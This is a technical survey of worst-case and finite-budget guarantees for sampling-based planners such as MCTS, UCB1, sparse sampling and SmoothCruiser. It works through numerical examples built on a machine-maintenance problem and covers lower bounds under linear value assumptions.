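# Performance guarantees for sampling-based tree search under compute limits

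## Planning by simulation and what a guarantee can say

Sampling-based tree search chooses an action by simulating possible futures. Starting from the present situation, a planner tries sequences of actions in a simulator, arranges the outcomes as a tree and picks the first action that does best in the simulations. Its budget is the number of simulator calls or simulations it may use before it must act, where a simulation is one simulated trajectory from the root of the tree downwards. The theory concerns how good the chosen action is when the budget runs out, and how large a budget is needed for a given quality.

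The usual model of the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a reward and a probability distribution over next states. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so a planner can ignore earlier states and actions. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

### A three-step problem solved exactly

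Suppose a machine is either good or worn, and each day its owner can run it or service it. Running a good machine earns 1 and leaves it good or worn with equal probability. Running a worn machine earns 0.2 and leaves it worn. Servicing earns nothing and always leaves the machine good. Three days remain, and the machine starts worn.

Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ below 1 multiplies each further step, so the value of a state under a policy is the expectation of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where rᵢ is the reward on step i. The action value Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For the best policy with h steps left, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, write the recursion

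V_h(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ E[V_{h−1}(s′)] }, with V₀ = 0,

where R(s, a) is the reward and s′ the random next state. The quantity in braces is the action value. With γ = 0.9 the machine problem works out like this, starting from the last day and going backwards:

| Days left | Good, run | Good, service | Worn, run | Worn, service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.9 |
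| 3 | 2.098 | 1.386 | 1.01 | 1.386 |

The entry 1.54, for instance, is 1 + 0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.2). At the root, the owner should service the machine, which has a value of 1.386. Running it instead lowers the value by 0.376, but a planner that looked only one day ahead would choose to run it.

Discounting also lets a planner cut off an endless problem after H steps. If no reward exceeds 1 in size, the rewards after step H change the total by at most γ^H/(1−γ). The factor 1/(1−γ) is called the effective horizon and is roughly the number of steps that matter. At γ = 0.9 it is 10 steps, but bringing the bound below 0.1 takes 44. Value iteration, the classical exact method, applies the same recursion to every state in repeated sweeps, and each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

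### When the states are too many to list

Value iteration needs a table that covers every state. Kearns and colleagues point out that with N states, just reading the transition probabilities can take time proportional to N², and writing down a policy takes space proportional to N. A full table for a million states and two actions has two trillion transition probabilities. Go has about 10^170 legal positions, according to *Multi-primitive in-memory computing for Monte Carlo tree search* (2026).

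Expanding the whole tree from the current state avoids the table, but the tree quickly becomes too large. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, put the number of moves available in a typical position at about 35 for chess and 180 for Go. Four moves of Go therefore give about a billion lines of play, and random transitions add further branches in problems that have them.

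An online planner chooses an action for the current state instead of computing a complete policy. The agent takes that action, observes the next state, and plans again. The planner needs a generative model, which is a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a sampled next state and reward. Given "good, run", the machine's simulator would return a reward of 1 and, half the time, a worn machine. The simulator provides only samples, not a table of probabilities, but unlike ordinary experience it lets the planner return to any state and try again. Kearns and colleagues used this set-up for sparse sampling, an algorithm whose running time per decision does not depend on N.

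An online planner is a policy that does a lot of computing at each state, so small losses at each decision add up. If the value of every chosen action is within δ of the best action value, the policy is within δ/(1−γ) of the best achievable return. At γ = 0.9, a loss of 0.01 per decision can become a total loss of 0.1. A policy is ε-optimal when it is within ε of the best achievable return.

### Choosing what to simulate next

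Suppose the tree has only one level. The planner faces K options, each simulation of an option returns a random payoff between 0 and 1, and the planner must decide which option to try next. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a row of slot machines. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proposed the rule UCB1: try every option once, then always take the option j with the largest

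x̄ⱼ + √(2 ln n / nⱼ),

where x̄ⱼ is its average payoff so far, nⱼ the number of times the planner has tried it, and n the total number of trials. Say that after 100 trials option A has an average of 0.6 from 80 trials and option B has 0.5 from 20. The scores are 0.60 + 0.34 = 0.94 and 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18, so UCB1 tries B.

The bonus has the size it does because of a standard concentration inequality: at trial t, the chance that an average misses its true mean by more than the bonus, in a given direction, is at most t⁻⁴. UCB1 picks an inferior option only if the best option's average is unusually low, the inferior option's average is unusually high, or the bonus is still large compared with the gap Δ between their true means. After 8 ln n/Δ² trials of the inferior option the last of these is impossible, and the other two are rare. Summing up, Auer and colleagues bound the expected cumulative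 regret, which is the total loss over all n trials from not always taking the best option, by

8 Σᵢ (ln n / Δᵢ) + (1 + π²/3) Σᵢ Δᵢ,

with both sums over the inferior options. For two options with means 0.9 and 0.6 and n = 10,000, that comes to about 247, against 1,500 for splitting the trials evenly. With means 0.55 and 0.45 the bound is 737, which is worse than the 500 that an even split would actually lose. The bound is correct in both cases but informative only in the first.

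### The Monte Carlo tree search loop

Real trees have many levels. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows one a simulation at a time, and each simulation has four steps:

1. Select. Starting at the root, move down through the stored nodes, at each one taking the action that a rule such as UCB1 ranks highest, until the stored tree ends.
2. Expand. Add at least one new node there.
3. Evaluate. Estimate the new node's value, either by playing random actions to the end or by querying a trained network.
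4. Back up. Update the visit count and average payoff of every node on the path back to the root.

UCT, the best-known version of MCTS, uses UCB1 at every node. Świechowski and colleagues trace MCTS to two papers from 2006 and credit it with raising Go programs from 14 kyu, an average amateur level, to 5 dan, just short of professional.

In the machine problem, suppose two simulations have started with "service" and returned 0.81 and 1.062. A third services the machine, runs it and, with the machine still good, runs it again, for a discounted return of 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The average for "service" rises to 1.194. (UCB1 would need these returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.) If every later action were random, the averages would converge to 0.774 for "service" and 0.533 for "run", well below the true values of 1.386 and 1.01. They approach the true values only as the search selects good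 actions more often deeper in the tree. The expected payoffs at the root therefore change during the search, which causes much of the difficulty in proving anything about MCTS, because the UCB1 theorem assumes that each option's expected payoff is fixed.

MCTS is an anytime method, meaning the planner can stop it at any point and take the best action found so far. Świechowski and colleagues define the best action as the root action with the highest average. The Go program in *Multi-primitive in-memory computing for Monte Carlo tree search* takes the most visited root action instead.

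### Kinds of guarantee

An asymptotic guarantee concerns the limit. As simulations grow without bound, the estimated value converges to the true one, or the chance of a wrong choice goes to zero. That is compatible with terrible play at any budget anyone can afford. A finite-budget guarantee has the number of simulations n in it. For a modified MCTS on problems with deterministic transitions, Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, give

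|E[V̂ₙ(s)] − V*(s)| ≤ γ^H ε₀ + O(n^(−1/2)),

where V̂ₙ is the estimate after n simulations, V* the true optimal value, H the depth of the search and ε₀ the largest error of the evaluator at the leaves. With γ = 0.9 and H = 10 the first term is 0.35ε₀, and no number of simulations removes it. Four times the simulations halve the second term. But the O hides a constant, so the formula gives a rate of improvement and no actual error for, say, n = 5,000.

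Guarantees also differ in which loss they limit. Cumulative regret includes the loss from every poor option the planner simulates. Simple regret includes only the loss from the final recommendation, μ* − μ_J, where μ* is the best option's mean and μ_J is the mean of the recommended option J. Simple regret is normally the right measure for a planner, since simulating a bad move takes the same computing time as simulating a good one. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, illustrate the difference by comparing a trial of treatments for a severe disease, where every badly treated patient counts, with tests of a face cream, where only the product that is eventually sold matters.

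Keeping cumulative regret low can conflict with recommending the best option. Suppose a planner has 1,000 simulations and two options. The safe option always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky option gives 1 or 0, and its chance of giving 1 is either 0.4 or 0.6, but which of these is unknown. One planner simulates the risky option 99 times, then uses the remaining 901 simulations on it if it gave 1 more than half the time, and on the safe option otherwise. A second planner simulates the risky option 999 times. If the chance is 0.4, the cumulative regret is about 12 for the first planner and 99.9 for the second. If the chance is 0.6, the first planner has about a 2% chance of switching to the safe option, in which case it stops simulating the risky one and recommends the wrong option. The second planner's chance of recommending the wrong option is below one in 100 million.

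Bubeck and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose a method keeps its expected cumulative regret within a constant multiple of f(n) on every problem whose payoffs are 0 or 1. Then for any three or more such options with distinct means below 1, some ordering of them gives an expected simple regret of at least (Δ/2)e^(−D f(n)), where Δ is the smallest gap and D depends on the options. UCB1's cumulative regret grows like ln n, so its simple regret can fall no faster than polynomially in n, while that of even sampling falls exponentially. This comparison applies to large n. Bubeck and colleagues also found that at moderate budgets, a UCB rule that recommends its most-played option can beat even sampling, which wastes trials on clearly inferior options.

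Worst-case guarantees hold for every problem of a class, and problem-dependent ones vary with features such as the gaps. For even sampling followed by the option with the highest average, Bubeck and colleagues bound the expected simple regret in both ways:

- problem-dependent: Σᵢ Δᵢ exp(−Δᵢ² ⌊n/K⌋)
- worst-case: 2√(K ln K/(n + K))

With two options and n = 1,000, the worst-case bound is 0.074. The problem-dependent bound is 0.016 when the gap is 0.02, and about 10⁻²⁰ when the gap is 0.3. The planner has no access to the gap, so it cannot determine in advance which of these figures applies. Better sampling cannot improve the worst case much, since every method has some problem on which its loss is at least (1/20)√(K/n).

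The guarantees so far fix the budget and bound the loss. Successive Rejects, a fixed-budget method that discards one option after each of K − 1 phases, has a simple regret of order exp(−cn/(h ln K)), where h = Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ² and c is a constant, according to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012). With ten options and nine gaps of 0.1, h ln K is about 2,070, so the bound is informative only when the budget n is much larger than that. A fixed-confidence method instead keeps sampling until, with probability at least 1 − δ, the recommended option is within ε of the best. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) lists this (ε, δ) criterion among the standard forms of pure exploration, and counts MCTS with a tree of depth one as a pure exploration problem. For two options, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the same kind of concentration inequality as above shows that 877 samples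 of each are enough, but this guarantee doesn't cover an agent that has to move after 200.

### Where such planners run now

Recent systems differ widely in how much they search. The Go program in *Multi-primitive in-memory computing for Monte Carlo tree search* typically uses 5,000 iterations per move. In theorem proving, the state is a partial proof in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and an action is a proof step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, report that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems (geometry excluded) with 300 simulations. Increasing its search from 2 minutes to 12 hours of one processor's time per problem, a factor of 360, raised the solve rate from 33.2% to 43.7%. *Aristotle* (2025) presents another Lean prover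 built on MCTS with a learned value function. The open prover of Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, runs 8,192 simulations per search and solves 79.9% of a standard competition-style test set within 32 attempts per problem. Searches over the reasoning steps of language models are far smaller. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, report typical ranges of 16 to 128 simulations for mathematics, 16 to 64 for code and 20 to 50 for agents. Even for a one-level tree with only ten candidate steps and 64 simulations divided evenly among them, the worst-case bound on the loss is 1.1, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) reports that running times for these searches vary widely, so limiting the number of simulations does not ensure that a search meets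 a deadline. Wei and colleagues find that search helps mainly where something reliable, such as a unit test, checks the final answer, and that extra simulations can make the answers worse when the scorer is only weakly related to correctness.

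## Sparse sampling and the price of a worst-case guarantee

Sparse sampling, the planner that Kearns and colleagues proposed, follows the exact recursion for V_h but replaces each expectation with an average over a few sampled next states. With h steps left in state s, it works like this:

1. If h = 0, return the value 0.
2. For each of the k actions, call the simulator C times. This gives the reward R(s, a) and C sampled next states.
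3. Estimate the value of every sampled next state by the same procedure, with h − 1 steps left.
4. Estimate the value of each action as R(s, a) + γ × (the average of its C next-state estimates).
5. Return the largest of the k action estimates as the value of s.

The planner starts at the current state with h = H and takes the action with the largest estimate. The tree has width C and depth H.

In the machine problem, suppose the machine is good, two days remain and C = 3. The three samples for "run" are good, good and worn. On the last day a good machine is worth 1 and a worn one 0.2, so the estimate for running is 1 + 0.9 × (1 + 1 + 0.2)/3 = 1.66, against a true value of 1.54. Servicing always leads to a good machine, and its estimate is exactly 0.9. The planner correctly runs the machine. It makes 6 simulator calls for the first day and 6 more from each of the 6 sampled states, for a total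 of 42. In general, nearly all of the calls are in the last level of the tree, which has (kC)^H of them.

That count does not depend on the number of states N, because the planner needs only the average value over an action's outcomes. The error of a sample average depends on the range of the values and the number of samples, not on how many outcomes there are. If an action has a billion equally likely outcomes, a thousand samples miss almost all of them and represent the full distribution very poorly, but for values between 0 and 10 they still estimate the average with a standard error of at most 0.16.

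### The theorem and a worked budget

Let Rmax be the largest size of any reward, so that no value exceeds Vmax = Rmax/(1−γ). Kearns and colleagues prove that for any ε > 0 and any MDP with k actions, sparse sampling is ε-optimal from every state if

λ = ε(1−γ)²/4,

H = ⌈log_γ(λ/Vmax)⌉,

C = (Vmax²/λ²) × [2H ln(kH Vmax²/λ²) + ln(Rmax/λ)].

The running time per decision is of order (kC)^H. Here λ is the sampling error that the proof allows at a single node.

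Take two actions, γ = 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and ε = 0.1. The formulas then give:

- Vmax = 10 and λ = 0.1 × 0.01/4 = 0.00025.
- H = ln(0.000025)/ln(0.9) = 10.597/0.10536 = 100.6, which rounds up to 101.
- Vmax²/λ² = 1.6 × 10⁹, and the bracket is 202 × 26.50 + 8.29 = 5,362, so C is about 8.6 × 10¹².
- kC is about 1.7 × 10¹³, or 10^13.234, and raising it to the power 101 gives about 10^1337 calls.

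Sparse sampling fixes H and C before it starts, so it would make all these calls even on an easy problem. For a small test problem with five actions and ε = 1, *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (2020) puts sparse sampling's budget at 8 × 10⁹ calls or more, while a planner with a problem-dependent bound stopped after at most 19,000.

Independence from N, the number of states, also helps only when N is extremely large. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019) shows that when a planner can list the states, on the order of Nk/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, times a logarithm, are enough to find a near-optimal policy for all of them. With two actions and as many states as Go (10^170), this is roughly 10^178 calls to the generative model, ignoring the constant. No computer could store a table of that many states, but at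 these settings the sparse-sampling bound is smaller only for problems with more than about 10^1300 states.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof begins with one action at one node. If the planner knew the true optimal value of each sampled next state, it would only have to average them. By a standard concentration inequality, the probability that this average differs from the true mean by more than λ is at most e^(−λ²C/Vmax²), which is e^(−5,362) in the worked example.

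In fact the planner averages estimates, which have errors of their own. Let αₙ be a bound on the error of an action's estimate with n steps left. Taking the maximum over actions does not enlarge the error, since the maximum of several numbers moves by no more than the numbers do. One level up, the average is therefore off by at most λ + αₙ, and discounting shrinks this:

αₙ₊₁ = γ(λ + αₙ), with α₀ = Vmax.

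Unrolling the recursion gives

α_H = λ(γ + γ² + … + γ^H) + γ^H Vmax ≤ λ/(1−γ).

The first term is the total sampling error across all levels, and the second is the loss from stopping at depth H. In the example they are 0.00225 and 0.00024. A deeper tree barely increases the sampling error, because errors far from the root have little effect on the root's value estimate.

This holds only if no average in the tree misses by more than λ. The union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of all the averages, puts the chance of any miss at no more than (kC)^H e^(−λ²C/Vmax²). A larger C makes the tree bigger, but the logarithm of the tree's size grows only like H ln C, while the exponent grows in proportion to C, so a large enough C makes the bound as small as needed. Kearns and colleagues choose C to bring the bound below δ = λ/Rmax, which is 0.00025 in the example. Their formula gives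 a much larger C than necessary, which lowers the bound to about 10^−992. The smallest C that meets the condition is about 4.8 × 10¹², but even that requires 10^1312 calls. The number is so large mainly because of the tree's depth. Even a tree with C = 1, which has no guarantee, would need 2^101 calls, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰.

What remains is to turn errors in the estimates into a loss for the whole policy. Two estimates can be wrong in opposite directions, so the chosen action can be worse than the best one by 2α_H, which is at most 2λ/(1−γ). With probability δ some average has missed, and the loss can then be as large as 2Vmax. The expected loss per decision is therefore at most

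β = 2λ/(1−γ) + 2δVmax.

(Kearns and colleagues use the looser bound 2λ/(1−γ) for α_H itself and leave out the doubling, so they arrive at the same total.)

The familiar limit of β/(1−γ) on the total loss now applies, and the lemma behind it holds for any planner. Suppose an agent follows the planner for its first j decisions and acts optimally afterwards. If the planner makes one more decision, it replaces an optimal action, j steps in the future, with one that is worse by at most β on average. Discounted to the present, this loss is at most γ^j β. Summing over all j gives β(1 + γ + γ² + …) = β/(1−γ). In the example, β = 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01, so the total loss is at most 0.1, as required. Because β already includes the chance of a bad search, the theorem doesn't need the qualifier "with high probability".

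### One rewarded leaf in a binary tree

RL Theory's *Online Planning* defines a planner's query cost as the largest number of simulator calls the planner makes on any MDP from any starting state. Kearns and colleagues show that every planner with a worst-case guarantee has a high query cost. Their hard problem is a binary tree of depth D = log_γ ε, where the two actions lead deterministically to the left and right child. One leaf, chosen at random, has reward Rmax, and every other state has reward zero.

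The simulator returns zero everywhere except at that leaf, so a failed call reveals nothing about which way to go. After checking m of the 2^D leaves, a planner has found the reward with probability m/2^D. It therefore needs a number of calls of order

2^D = (1/ε)^(1/log₂(1/γ)).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, D is 21.9 and 2^D is about 3.8 million.

That figure is right only up to a constant factor. When Rmax = 1, a leaf at depth log_γ ε is worth exactly ε, so a planner could ignore it and still be ε-optimal. At depth 21 the leaf is worth 0.109 and there are 2.1 million leaves, but a planner that reached the right one 9% of the time would still be ε-optimal. These corrections change the constant in front of 2^D but not its growth.

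The argument counts simulator calls and places no limit on the computing a planner does between them. Even a planner with infinite computing power would have to make the calls, so the argument needs no unproved assumption about hard problems, such as P ≠ NP. It does not cover a planner that can read the simulator's code, however, since the code might show where the reward is.

The bound rises steeply with the horizon. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it is about 10^69 calls, so no planner limited to simulator calls can achieve this guarantee with a feasible number of them.

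### Closing the gap between the bounds

For a fixed γ, the lower bound is a polynomial in 1/ε, with exponent 6.6 at γ = 0.9. The running time of sparse sampling is (1/ε)^O(log(1/ε)), which grows faster than any polynomial because it depends on C raised to the power H, where C grows roughly like 1/ε² and H like log(1/ε). In 2001 Kearns and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm or a better lower bound would close this gap.

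Plain nested averaging cannot close this gap. *Efficient Learning for Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes via Multilevel Monte Carlo* (Meunier, Reisinger and Zhang, 2025) explains why for a method closely related to sparse sampling. Averaging M samples leaves an error of order 1/√M at every level, so M has to grow as the target error ε shrinks, and a tree with n levels requires at least M^n samples.

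Beck, Jentzen and colleagues (2023), in *Nonlinear Monte Carlo methods with polynomial runtime for Bellman equations*, get around this by estimating differences. Let Q_l be the action values after l rounds of the exact recursion. Then

Qₙ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ E[max_b Q_l(s′, b) − max_b Q_{l−1}(s′, b)],

where the sum runs from l = 0 to n − 1 and the subtracted term is absent at l = 0. All but the last of these terms cancel, so the formula is just the ordinary recursion written at greater length. But the differences shrink as l grows, and a small quantity needs few samples for a given absolute error. The method uses M^(n−l) samples for the term at level l. It spends most of its samples on crude estimates that cost little, and only M on the most accurate and expensive ones.

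M can now stay fixed while ε shrinks. Each extra round multiplies the number of calls by about 3M and the error bound by some α < 1, so the number of calls is polynomial in 1/ε with exponent ln(3M)/ln(1/α). The theorem covers any discounted MDP with finitely many actions and bounded rewards, and it uses the ordinary maximum. In the worked example, M = 10⁵ is close to the best choice and gives α = 0.912 and an exponent of 137. The error bound after n rounds is 15αⁿ. An expected loss of 0.01 per decision requires a root-mean-square error of 0.005, which takes n = 87 rounds and about 10^477 calls.

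| ε | Lower bound, up to a constant | Multilevel method | Sparse sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.8 × 10⁶ | 10^477 | 10^1337 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 10^614 | 10^1893 |
| 0.001 | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | 10^751 | 10^2541 |

Each tenfold reduction in ε multiplies the computation required by the multilevel method by a constant factor of 10^137. For sparse sampling, the factor grows with successive reductions, from about 10^556 to 10^648.

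Beck and colleagues' theorem gives a polynomial worst-case bound without smoothing, and Meunier and colleagues cite it as one. This answers the question from 2001 by showing that polynomial dependence on 1/ε is achievable. However, Dam (2026), in *Second-Order Smooth Planning with Optimal-Transport Bellman Smoothing*, still writes that no such bound is known. Dam's own planner gets a polynomial bound by smoothing the maximum. The gap between the exponents of 6.6 and 137 remains, and both exponents grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Beck and colleagues warn that their method may be impractical for that reason.

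### Ways to shrink the tree

Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the computation. One is to sample less at greater depth, where errors matter less, by using γ^(2i) C samples per action at depth i. They report that the error rises only a little and that the running time falls to the square root of the original. This is accurate for very small ε, but at ε = 0.1 the reduction is smaller. Every level now contributes the same γλ to the error at the root, for a total of Hγλ, about ten times the sampling error of the full tree. Taking more samples at the root to compensate brings the total to about 10^1084 calls, while the square root of the original would be about 10^668.

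Another way to reduce the budget is to replace the zeros at the bottom of the tree with estimates of the value function. In the error recursion, α₀ then drops from Vmax to the largest error of those estimates. If values reach 10 and the estimates are never off by more than 0.1, the required depth falls from 101 to 57 and the budget falls to about 10^740 calls. The guarantee then depends on a bound on the estimation error at every state, which is hard to establish for a trained network.

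A planner with a deadline instead of a target accuracy can start with a large ε and lower it while time remains. However, the theorem provides no guarantee for any stage that a real machine could complete. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the formulas require about 10^501 calls even for ε = 10, although every policy is already within 10 of optimal.

Merging repeated states can save far more computation. When two nodes at the same depth have the same state, the planner keeps one and drops the other's subtree. The merged nodes then share their errors, but the union bound does not require independent errors, and Kearns and colleagues state that the important properties still hold. If only N₀ states are reachable, no level has more than N₀ nodes. The machine problem has two states, so a tree of depth 101 has at most 201 nodes to expand and needs about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ calls at the same C.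 In a deterministic problem, all C samples of an action are identical, so the tree has k^H leaves instead of (kC)^H.

Exact repeats almost never happen when states are continuous, like a robot's position and speed. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) instead shares samples by drawing one common layer of next states for each depth. The planner uses the whole layer to evaluate every candidate action in the layer above, weighting each next state by how likely the action is to lead there relative to how likely the planner was to draw it. The layers do not branch, and the error bounds grow only polynomially with the horizon if the common layer overlaps enough with the outcomes of every action. The tree with the hidden leaf has no such overlap, since each action in each state leads to a different single successor.

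## Assumptions that make the budget polynomial

Every planner that has only a simulator needs many calls to solve the tree with the hidden leaf. To use fewer calls, a planner needs either an easier goal or extra information about the problem. Entropy regularization changes the goal by rewarding the planner for keeping its choices partly random. Linear value functions provide extra information in the form of a list of features, from which the planner could compute optimal values if it knew the right weights.

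### Softening the maximum

The entropy of a policy π at a state is −Σ π(a) ln π(a). It is zero when the choice is certain and ln K when the policy chooses evenly among K actions. An entropy-regularized MDP adds a bonus of λ times the entropy at every step. The best achievable value is then

V(s) = λ ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ),

and the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ). This soft maximum exceeds the largest action value by at most λ ln K. In the machine problem the action values at the root are 1.386 and 1.01. Softening only that first choice with λ = 0.1 gives a value of 1.388 and a 98% chance of servicing the machine. With λ = 1 the value is 1.909 and the chance is 59%.

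The ordinary maximum has a corner wherever two actions tie. Suppose the true action values are 1.00 and 1.01 and a planner estimates them as 1.01 and 1.00. It picks the first action and loses 0.01, which is as large as the error in each estimate. The soft maximum is smooth, and its slope in each action value is the probability of that action. A linear approximation around the estimates Q̂ has an error of at most (1/λ) Σ (Q − Q̂)², which is 0.002 when λ = 0.1 and both estimates are off by 0.01.

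Grill, Domingues and colleagues (2019), in *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games*, built the planner SmoothCruiser on this property. To estimate the value of a state with tolerance ε, where ε is below a threshold κ = λ(1−√γ)/K, it works as follows:

1. Estimate every action value to within √(κε), by averaging recursive estimates of next-state values.
2. Draw one action A from the soft policy p that these estimates imply.
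3. Call the simulator once with A, for a reward R and a next state, and estimate that state's value V̂ recursively with tolerance ε/√γ.
4. Return F(Q̂) − Σ p(a)Q̂(a) + R + γV̂, where F is the soft maximum.

The returned number is noisy, but its mean is within ε of the true value. The linear approximation contributes at most (1/λ) × K × κε = (1−√γ)ε to the error, and the recursive call contributes at most γ × ε/√γ = √γ ε.

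The saving comes from step 1. An accuracy of order √ε takes about 1/ε samples, where sparse sampling would need 1/ε². Each of those samples needs a value estimate with tolerance of order √ε, which takes about 1/√ε samples, and so on. The exponents 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to 2. At the root, SmoothCruiser averages about 1/ε² of these noisy values, which brings the total to about 1/ε⁴. (For a fixed chance of success, the proved bound is 1/ε^(4+c) for every c > 0.)

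The bound's constant factor is enormous. At tolerances above κ, the linear approximation is too inaccurate to use, so SmoothCruiser falls back on nested averaging, much like sparse sampling. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, κ is 0.0026, and a single value estimate at that tolerance already takes more than 10^2100 calls. Grill and colleagues describe the algorithm as impractical in most situations.

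### Shrinking the softening

The softened value can differ from the original by up to λ ln K/(1−γ), which is 0.69 in this example. An exponent of 4 is below the 6.6 that the hidden-leaf bound requires for the original problem at γ = 0.9. The bound doesn't apply to the softened problem because the leaf has little effect on its value. Once the leaf's advantage is small compared with λ, the soft policy chooses almost evenly between actions, and about half of the advantage disappears at each level up the tree. A leaf at depth 21 is worth 0.109 at the root of the original problem. With λ = 0.1, it raises the softened value by only about 0.000004, so a planner can miss it and still estimate that value accurately.

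Suppose a planner shrinks λ until the softening accounts for at most half of the permitted error ε. Then λ = ε(1−γ)/(2 ln K), and the threshold becomes

κ = ε(1−√γ)(1−γ)/(2K ln K).

With two actions and γ = 0.9, κ is about 540 times smaller than ε, however small ε is. Tolerances only grow with depth in the recursion, so they never fall below κ and SmoothCruiser never uses the linear approximation. It does nested averaging throughout, and the number of calls is again (1/ε)^O(log(1/ε)). Requesting more accuracy than necessary, to get below κ, doesn't help either, because the constant in the 1/ε⁴ bound includes the calls needed for an estimate at tolerance κ. The number of those calls grows faster than any polynomial as κ shrinks.

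When the discount factor γ is above 0.84, the hidden-leaf exponent exceeds 4, so no algorithm could keep the exponent of 4 for the original problem. A polynomial whose exponent depends on γ is still possible, and the multilevel method of Beck and colleagues achieves one without softening.

### A second-order version

Dam extends the approximation by one more term. If the approximation's error shrinks like the β-th power of the error in Q̂, the same kind of count gives about 1/ε^(2+2/(β−1)) calls in total. The exponent is 4 for a linear approximation (β = 2) and 3 for a quadratic one (β = 3). The quadratic term depends on squared errors in the action values. Squaring a single noisy estimate would add its variance as bias, so Dam's planner multiplies two independent estimates instead.

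Dam also replaces the entropy bonus with one based on optimal transport, which measures the cost of turning one distribution into another. The designer can use the transport costs to specify which actions resemble each other. When those costs are set to zero, the method reduces to ordinary entropy regularization with the same stated rate, so the claimed improvement comes from the quadratic term.

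The proof of the 1/ε³ rate has a gap. SmoothCruiser makes one recursive call with tolerance ε/√γ, but Dam's planner makes five, with one for the linear term and four for the quadratic term. The proof treats the five as a constant factor, but each of those calls makes five more. At γ = 0.9, every tenfold reduction in ε adds about 44 levels of recursion and multiplies the number of calls by more than 10^30. The exponent of 1/ε at this γ is therefore about 32.6 for the algorithm as written. The argument for an exponent of 3 works only when 5√γ < 1, or γ < 0.04.

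A repair looks possible. In the quadratic term, the error of a recursive estimate is multiplied by a difference of order ε^(1/3), so a tolerance of order ε^(2/3) should be enough for those four calls, which would then no longer dominate the count. A complete proof would also have to control the bias from clipping each noisy estimate to the range of possible values.

Dam does not claim the 1/ε³ rate for the original, unsoftened problem. If the softening shrinks in proportion to ε, the first estimates must be accurate to order ε instead of ε^(1/3), and the quadratic approximation saves nothing.

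### Optimal values that are linear in known features

A planner can use knowledge about the values instead of changing the goal. Suppose each state s has d numerical features φ(s), and the optimal value is a weighted sum of them, v*(s) = ⟨φ(s), θ*⟩, with the same unknown weights θ* in every state. In chess, the features might be piece counts and the weights the worth of each piece. One can make the same assumption about the optimal action values, q*(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ*⟩. Either way, only the d weights are unknown. Ordinary regression could find them with few samples if the simulator returned optimal values, but the simulator returns only rewards and next states.

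Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that linear q* is not enough. Take any planner that is always within 9/128 of optimal on problems with rewards between 0 and 1 and H steps. For large enough d and H, its worst-case number of calls is at least of order

min(e^Ω(d), 2^H),

even if it knows all the features in advance and transitions are deterministic.

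In the hard problem, one secret action is best in every state where the game is still running. Taking it earns a reward and ends the game. The other actions mostly lead deeper into a tree, where the last step gives a reward of 1 with exponentially small probability and 0 otherwise. The features of different actions point in nearly perpendicular directions, so trying one action gives almost no information about another. The planner must either try a large share of the actions or measure a tiny probability at the bottom of the tree. With 10,001 features and 50 steps, the lower bound is 2^50, about 10^15 calls, ignoring constants, and the construction needs about 10^34 actions.

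*TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) shows that planning can require exponentially many calls even with far fewer actions. With at least m = min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)) actions, the worst-case number of calls is 2^Ω(m), whether v*, q* or both are linear on all reachable states. For d = 10,000 features and H = 100 steps, m is only ten. The exponent is also only of order ten, so the result matters for much larger problems.

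If the number of actions A is fixed and v* is linear in the features, a polynomial number of calls is enough for near-optimal planning. *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability* (Weisz, Amortila and colleagues, 2021) introduces TensorPlan, a planner that stays within δ of optimal over an episode with poly((dH/δ)^A, B) calls. Here B is a known bound on the length of θ*, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and feature vectors have length at most 1. Transitions can be random, and the planner requires features only for states it has encountered.

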